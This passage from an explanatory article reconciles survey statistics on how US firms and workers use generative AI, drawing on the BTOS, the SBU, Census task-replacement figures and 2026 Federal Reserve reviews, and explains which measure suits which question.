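Workers' use is similarly narrow. Among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85% report that workers use it to write or edit, about half to search for information, and only 13% to code. Tabarrok adds that 64% of adopters changed nothing about the business to accommodate AI, about 15% trained existing staff, and just over 1% hired anyone with AI skills. With so little reorganisation, it isn't surprising that few executives have seen a change in sales per employee.

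Two figures on tasks seem to conflict. Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms use AI solely to help with employees' existing tasks, while Tabarrok reports that only 44% of AI users say it helps with such tasks at all. Both can be right if the 66% leaves out firms where AI changed no tasks. Bonney and colleagues also report that 91% use AI to help with existing tasks, whether or not they use it in other ways. If that 91% and Tabarrok's 44% refer to the same firms, only about half of AI users reported any effect on tasks.

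About a tenth of AI users told the Census Bureau that AI had performed a task an employee used to do. Among them, the share reporting that AI had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years, and the share reporting a moderate number rose from 13% to 22%.

Bonney and colleagues also found that firms using AI in more functions, or investing more in changing their operations, were more likely to report job cuts because of AI. They found no significant link between workers' use of AI and job cuts after accounting for those two factors. These are only correlations, but they fit the pattern in the executives' answers. A firm whose staff write emails with a chatbot has little reason to employ fewer people yet, but its executives may still expect cuts if they later reorganise the business around AI.

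### Which measure suits which question

Allen recommends the BTOS for the share of American businesses that use AI and the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who use generative AI in their jobs. He treats the SBU's 78% as a good upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work. It would be a poor estimate of how many people use AI themselves, because an employee at a firm that uses AI may have no access to it.

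Later in 2026, other Federal Reserve Board staff reviewed the wider evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. This is consistent with both surveys, since most businesses in the BTOS don't report using AI, and most executives in the SBU report using it without any effect on sales or jobs.

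Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that datasets can lead to different conclusions because they measure different things, such as whether firms invent AI or use it, and whether they build it in-house or buy it. The BTOS counts a software company that trains its own models and a dentist who subscribes to a chatbot each as one firm using AI. The SBU's adoption rate doesn't distinguish building AI from buying it either. Researchers would need other data, such as each firm's spending on AI or the people it hires to build it, to find out whether firms that develop AI grow faster than firms that only use it.
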